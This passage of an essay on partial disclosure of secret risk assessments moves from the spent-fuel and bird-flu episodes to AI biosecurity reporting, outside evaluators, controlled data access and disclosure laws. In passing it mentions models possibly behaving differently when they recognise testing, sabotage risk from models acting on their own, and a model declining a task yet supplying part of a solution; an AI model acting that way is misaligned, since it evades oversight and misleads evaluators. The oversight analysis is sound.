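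The Academies then tried to publish a version without the sensitive details. The regulator objected that the text still contained information that could help terrorists, and the two sides argued for months. In March 2005, while they were still arguing, the regulator sent Congress its own unclassified account of the study, in which it disputed some of the panel's conclusions. For a few weeks, the public had only this account and could not read the report itself. The Washington Post reported that officials at the Academies considered the account misleading.

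The Academies released the public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, in April 2005. According to a note to readers, it contained all the findings and recommendations, some slightly reworded, but left out details that terrorists might exploit. The panel also said that the public text accurately summarized the secret one. Readers no longer had to rely on the regulator for the panel's conclusions, though they still had to trust the panel about the evidence.

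The panel corrected a judgement more than a calculation. It found that neither the regulator nor the independent analysts had done enough work to know how each pool would behave. The regulator later commissioned more studies and required plants to prepare for the loss of water from a pool. In 2008, however, it rejected petitions from Massachusetts and California about the danger of pool fires. It relied partly on research that the public could not read in full, so the states could challenge its reasoning but not all of its evidence.

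The panel found that security restrictions were slowing efforts to fix weaknesses, because the regulator did not share enough of its analysis with the plant operators and cask manufacturers that would have to make the repairs. The panel also wanted an independent organisation to examine the security measures around the fuel. Another Academies panel reported in 2016 that this had still not happened.

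### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper about H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Each researcher's team had produced a form that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as substitutes for humans. The US National Institutes of Health had helped fund both projects.

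The US government showed the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a group of outside experts that advises it on research that could be misused. In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice, which was that the journals should publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government could only ask the authors and editors to comply.

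The board wanted some people to have the details. Scientists who monitor wild viruses could use them to recognise dangerous changes, and others might need them to test vaccines and drugs. The government therefore said it would develop a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need for them.

Redaction looked like a compromise between open publication and classification. US policy had long left basic research unrestricted unless it was classified, and classification rules exclude basic research not clearly related to national security. The US government also had little power to classify work done in a Dutch laboratory. Voluntary redaction avoided these difficulties, but no legal mechanism supported it.

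Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences during the argument over spent fuel. He made the journal's response depend on a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to responsible scientists who asked for it.

The government had no such plan, and writing one proved difficult. Someone had to decide whether to give the full papers to vaccine companies, university laboratories and health ministries in the countries where H5N1 was circulating. Someone also had to store the papers, check applicants from around the world and deal with leaks. US export rules largely exempt research intended for publication, so if the authors agreed to withhold their methods, they might need a licence to share those methods with a foreign colleague. If a federal agency held the full text, anyone could try to obtain it under the Freedom of Information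 Act.

Fairness was also a concern, because countries that had supplied virus samples for research expected to benefit from the results. Some might have stopped sending samples if an American office could refuse them access to those results.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together the two lead researchers, journal representatives, funders and laboratory directors, among others. The participants concluded that nobody could set up a system for restricted sharing quickly enough and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Many of them worked on influenza or had a stake in publication, so they were not neutral. But their practical objection did not depend on their motives, since nobody had produced a workable system.

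The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately enable someone to cause harm, and had heard new evidence that the details could improve the monitoring of wild viruses.

Early accounts had given many people the impression that Fouchier's virus was both easily spread and deadly. He had also explained that the ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. Board members disagreed about how much of this was new. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that the organisers had designed the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. He said the board had heard mainly from people who favoured publication.

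The government accepted the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence. Nobody received the withheld methods through an official system for approved readers, so the episode doesn't show whether such a system would have worked. The US government had recommended one without knowing how to run it, and designers of controlled access to biological data for AI now face the same problem.

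The delay may still have been useful. The extra months gave Fouchier time to clarify his results and the board a chance to reconsider after hearing from flu researchers and health officials. Publishing only the conclusions in January might have entrenched the mistaken impression, because most scientists would not have had the data to correct it.

### Who controlled access, and what got corrected

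In the last row of the table, an error counts as identifiable if outsiders can point to a specific claim that someone showed to be wrong and then corrected.

| | Later Bioterrorism Risk Assessments | Spent nuclear fuel study | Bird flu papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the readers? | DHS | The Academies chose the panel; the government controlled access to secrets | Journals chose peer reviewers and the US government consulted its advisory board; nobody selected readers for the withheld methods |
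| What did they see? | Other departments saw drafts and results; HHS lacked the software and main data for the 2006 and 2008 editions | Classified briefings and studies, some unfinished | The advisory board saw the full papers |
| Who controlled the public text? | DHS, which also checked GAO's 2011 draft for sensitive material | The Academies wrote it, but the regulator could hold up sensitive passages | The authors and journals, under pressure from two governments |
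| Was an identifiable error corrected? | Not that outsiders can verify; officials reported 62 updated data points | No single error, but the public version corrected a one-sided account of the findings | Yes, the belief that the airborne virus had killed ferrets |

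## What partial disclosure has been tried for AI systems?

In 2012 the US government wanted to give approved readers the full bird flu papers but had no system for it. Since then, AI developers, researchers and legislators have tried several ways of sharing part of a secret assessment, usually with written rules. Most of these arrangements began in 2025 or later, so there is more evidence about their rules than their results.

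### A standard for public reports

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is a checklist of what a developer should publish about a chemical or biological question set. Its eight authors, some from SecureBio and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, consulted 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The 28 criteria cover a test's purpose, how it was built and marked, how the testers got the model to do its best, the scores, the comparison with human performance and the developer's conclusions. No more than about 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only to tests marked by people and three others only to tests marked by software.

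A report gets one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. For test length, the minimum is reporting how many questions the model answered. If the developer used only some of the test's questions, full credit also requires reporting how many there were originally and how the developer chose among them. That information would have explained why four of OpenAI's scores were exactly 39.4%, which had puzzled Righetti.

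Developers don't lose points for withholding dangerous details. They can black out the name of a pathogen or the steps of a procedure in a sample question. They can also omit a passage if they show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement about it. Readers then have to trust the independent body instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the body has the right experts and nothing to lose by criticising the company.

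The only published STREAM scores that bear on this history are for the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that eight of 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and the remaining seven were not met by any. With half a point for each partly met criterion, a report that combined the best practice of all three companies would score 12 out of 23. None of the companies gave a sample question, a full account of how they had prompted the model, or the results that would have changed their conclusions.

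Some of the omissions affected what readers would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model must find all the correct answers, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the reviewers compared it with human scores from other publications, it beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the humans had taken one of the tests in the harder format.

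A developer could describe a worthless test perfectly and get full marks under STREAM. STREAM acknowledges this limitation and warns against using its scores to judge whether a model is safe. It argues that outsiders can't identify a bad test without a good description of it, and Ho and Berg's criticism of Anthropic's uplift trial supports this. A more serious limitation is that the first version of STREAM doesn't cover expert red-teaming or uplift trials, which excludes, for example, the experts' conversations with Mythos 5 about novel weapons.

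It is hard to tell whether STREAM has changed what companies publish, because all three reports came out before the standard did. Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who scored the reports, also helped write the standard, though they invited the companies to dispute the scores. They recommended that OpenAI publish the indicative thresholds it was then using internally. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains such thresholds, but OpenAI may have included them for reasons other than the recommendation.

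### Government testing before release

Government institutes can see more than the readers of a system card. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In September 2025 the two companies described their work with the American and British institutes. Both had provided early versions of their safeguards, models with some protections switched off, and internal information.

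The developer receives the detailed findings, and the public usually gets a summary, if anything. In biology, the best-documented results are fixes. Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards because of one weakness the government testers found, and OpenAI also reported fixing problems. Neither company described changing its judgement of what a model could do. The public accounts are good evidence that government testers can improve safeguards, but they don't show whether the testers have ever corrected a company's judgement about a biological threshold.

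SecureBio, a private tester, has published more about a single model. In April 2026 it had a week to test two early versions of GPT-5.5. It ran its question sets and had three biologists with doctorates talk with the models for about 22 hours. The models usually kept to general advice and withheld practical details. SecureBio concluded that this probably limited their usefulness to novices, but that experienced scientists might still get help with planning.

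SecureBio also found that in some tests GPT-5.5 declined the task and then supplied part of a correct solution, so a simple count of refusals would have overstated the protection. SecureBio disclosed that it had not systematically tried to defeat the safeguards, and that frequent refusals had made some results hard to interpret. It could publish these conclusions and limitations without printing the dangerous answers. A government institute could do the same, unless its agreement with the developer or its use of classified information prevented it.

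Governments can offer knowledge of classified threats, which SecureBio can't. But these agreements allow a developer to decline testing. Anthropic did not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times account cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the decision had caused concern in the British government.

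Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that companies may share more with a partner than with a regulator. The two companies' accounts from 2025 support this, since both handed over unfinished safeguards that no law required them to reveal. An institute can also test a model after its release, but its findings then can't delay the launch, and it may not have access to a version without safeguards.

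### Reviewers who read the full report

Under another arrangement, an outside group reads a developer's complete risk report and publishes its opinion. METR has done this several times for Anthropic. It checks the company's evidence and reasoning rather than building its own assessment from scratch, much as the National Research Council committee reviewed DHS's method without producing its own ranking of agents.

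The first of these was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment.

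The second review led to a revision that outsiders could track. Anthropic published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026 and sent METR a new version on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the March version generally clear, but suggested further analysis in places. METR published separate reviews of the two versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version. The National Research Council committee, by contrast, did not list the changes it made after DHS's security check.

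METR was more critical in May. Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR saw five passages redacted from the public report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not mean that METR thought the risk was high. But someone who read only the public report could not have known whether the redacted passages filled the gaps. METR (2026) again expected Anthropic to change the public text, and promised another review if the changes affected its opinions.

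None of these reviews examined biological weapons. Anthropic's claim about automated research applied to "any domain", which could include biology, but METR did not assess whether Claude could help someone make a weapon.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, sets terms for future reviews. Anthropic may redact its public reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, among others. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. In a full external review, at least one reviewer must receive each section, and Anthropic may remove only what it must for legal reasons. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. They can't publish confidential information, but they can criticise the report, the redactions and Anthropic's conduct. They must also consider whether anything the public can't see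 is important to their disagreements with the company.

Those terms are strong, but the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. There is no equivalent rule for biology. If Anthropic decided that a model could help create novel biological weapons and redacted most of its evidence, the policy would not automatically require an outside review unless the model had also crossed the AI research threshold.

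Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could still demand a review. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes, they gained the power to request reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic says it won't use groups whose success depends entirely on working with it and similar companies. These rules only partly answer the objection that Anthropic picks its own critics, because Anthropic proposes the candidates and can rewrite the policy.

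### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who reads a finished report has to trust that the developer investigated the right things. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company.

Apollo Research, an evaluation group that had been preparing for such work, made the case for it that month in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise while staff are developing it or using it internally. It adds that such tests reveal little about the company's monitoring, and that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. These arguments mainly concern AI systems that act against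 their developers' wishes. In biology, an embedded evaluator could instead check, for example, whether staff had dropped an awkward test or changed a threshold after seeing the score.

Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR is to see more of this material and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. SecureBio has the expertise to examine biological risks, but the employee-like access announced the same day was for METR.

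Control over publication has been the most contentious issue. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

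The second proposal would have a drawback for outsiders. An evaluator who knew two companies' methods could tell whether their biological tests were comparable, which Ho and Berg could not determine from public documents.

Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. That disclosure lets readers treat a conclusion with more caution if important evidence is missing.

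Some evidence suggests that developers can accept less control over external evaluations. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided non-public information about the risks from their internal use of AI. METR said it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier external evaluations.

Financial ties between evaluator and developer create another conflict of interest. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work, although the two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that do other significant business with the developer. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds,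 which would avoid this conflict but limit the work to groups that can raise the money.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said of METR's team, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. That is a good reason not to treat its work as a full audit, but a small team can check specific claims without reading everything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators do this by trying to confirm or refute a developer's statements about safety. It also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the company ignores their findings.

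Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In 2006 Stephen Pollock and a Battelle statistician improved the calculation of DHS's risk shares by exchanging emails. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI denied this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders.

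On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He hoped OpenAI would treat it as a first step. METR's team at Anthropic had been working for about a month by then, which was too short to judge whether closer access leads to better corrections.

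### Controlled access to research data

In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere published a paper on AI and biosecurity in *Science*, but placed some of the data and software with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Before publication, they had set up a system for sharing the hazardous data only with approved scientists.

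Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the system, in which IBBIS holds the material in tiers according to how dangerous it could be. The lowest tiers contain low-risk summaries, the middle ones contain sensitive technical data, and the highest contain the most critical software. Researchers who apply to IBBIS give their identity, employer and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. Before receiving anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality.

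The tiers let an applicant who needs only a table of results receive it without the software. IBBIS can release material once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided an endowment to pay for the work.

Some of the people the researchers consulted wanted full publication so that anyone could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted tighter restrictions. Controlled access partly satisfies the first group, because approved scientists can repeat the analysis. But it excludes people who have no institution to vouch for them and people who might have noticed an error by chance.

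Giving more people access to the data increases the chance of finding errors, but also the chance of a leak. Suppose each reader has a 10% chance of spotting a particular error and a 1% chance of leaking the data, independently of the others.

| Approved readers | Chance that someone finds the error | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% |

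On these invented figures, going from 10 readers to 50 makes it almost certain that someone finds the error but quadruples the risk of a leak. The right number of readers depends on how much harm a leak would do, which is why there are tiers. A confidentiality agreement may deter a careless reader, but IBBIS can't retrieve a file once someone has passed it on.

Microsoft's account dates from the launch and has no figures for applications, approvals or refusals. Outsiders would need those figures to judge whether the committee is too strict or too lenient. IBBIS could publish these totals, and its general reasons for refusing people, without revealing any of the data.

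### Legal duties

The arrangements so far depend on the developer's consent, but California, New York and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
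| Who enforces it? | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Outside testing or audit | Not required | Not required | The code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

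California's SB 53 lets developers redact safety documents but makes them keep the full text for five years. It explicitly covers the risk that a model will give expert-level help with biological weapons. With each new model, a large developer has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how far it used outside evaluators. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks.

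No California agency automatically receives the redacted passages. The attorney general could subpoena them in an investigation or obtain them in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to look. An employee might provide one, since the law protects staff who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the attorney general. The law doesn't give the same protection to someone who takes their concerns to an outside evaluator.

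Developers decide for themselves what to redact, which is an obvious weakness. The duty to keep the unredacted original partly addresses this, because a company that redacts an embarrassing result by citing "public safety" creates a record that could later be used against the company if somebody reads it. The argument between DHS and the committee over who received the classified report, and when, shows how useful dated records can be.

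New York's legislature originally wanted stronger rights of inspection. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's full safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Developers would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The new office may be able to ask for more than California does, but it has not begun enforcing the law.

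An early version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. Illinois's SB 315 revisits the question of audits.

European officials see much more. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. For their most capable models, they promise to give the AI Office a safety report, normally by the time the model is released, with no redactions except those required by national security law. They must keep their records for at least ten years after the release. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

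A company that refuses to sign still faces scrutiny under the AI Act itself, which lets the Commission demand documents, test a model and appoint independent experts to help. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

In Europe, signatories have to publish a summary of their reports only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial and security information. California guarantees the public more published material, but its officials have no routine access to the omitted information.

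Critics of the European approach can point out that officials may lack the expertise to find mistakes in a long technical report, and that a central collection of unredacted reports would attract spies. Outside experts could make up for a shortage of staff, but the code doesn't make clear how much access and time they should get. An evaluator given a few days with a heavily restricted model might satisfy the rule's wording and still learn very little.
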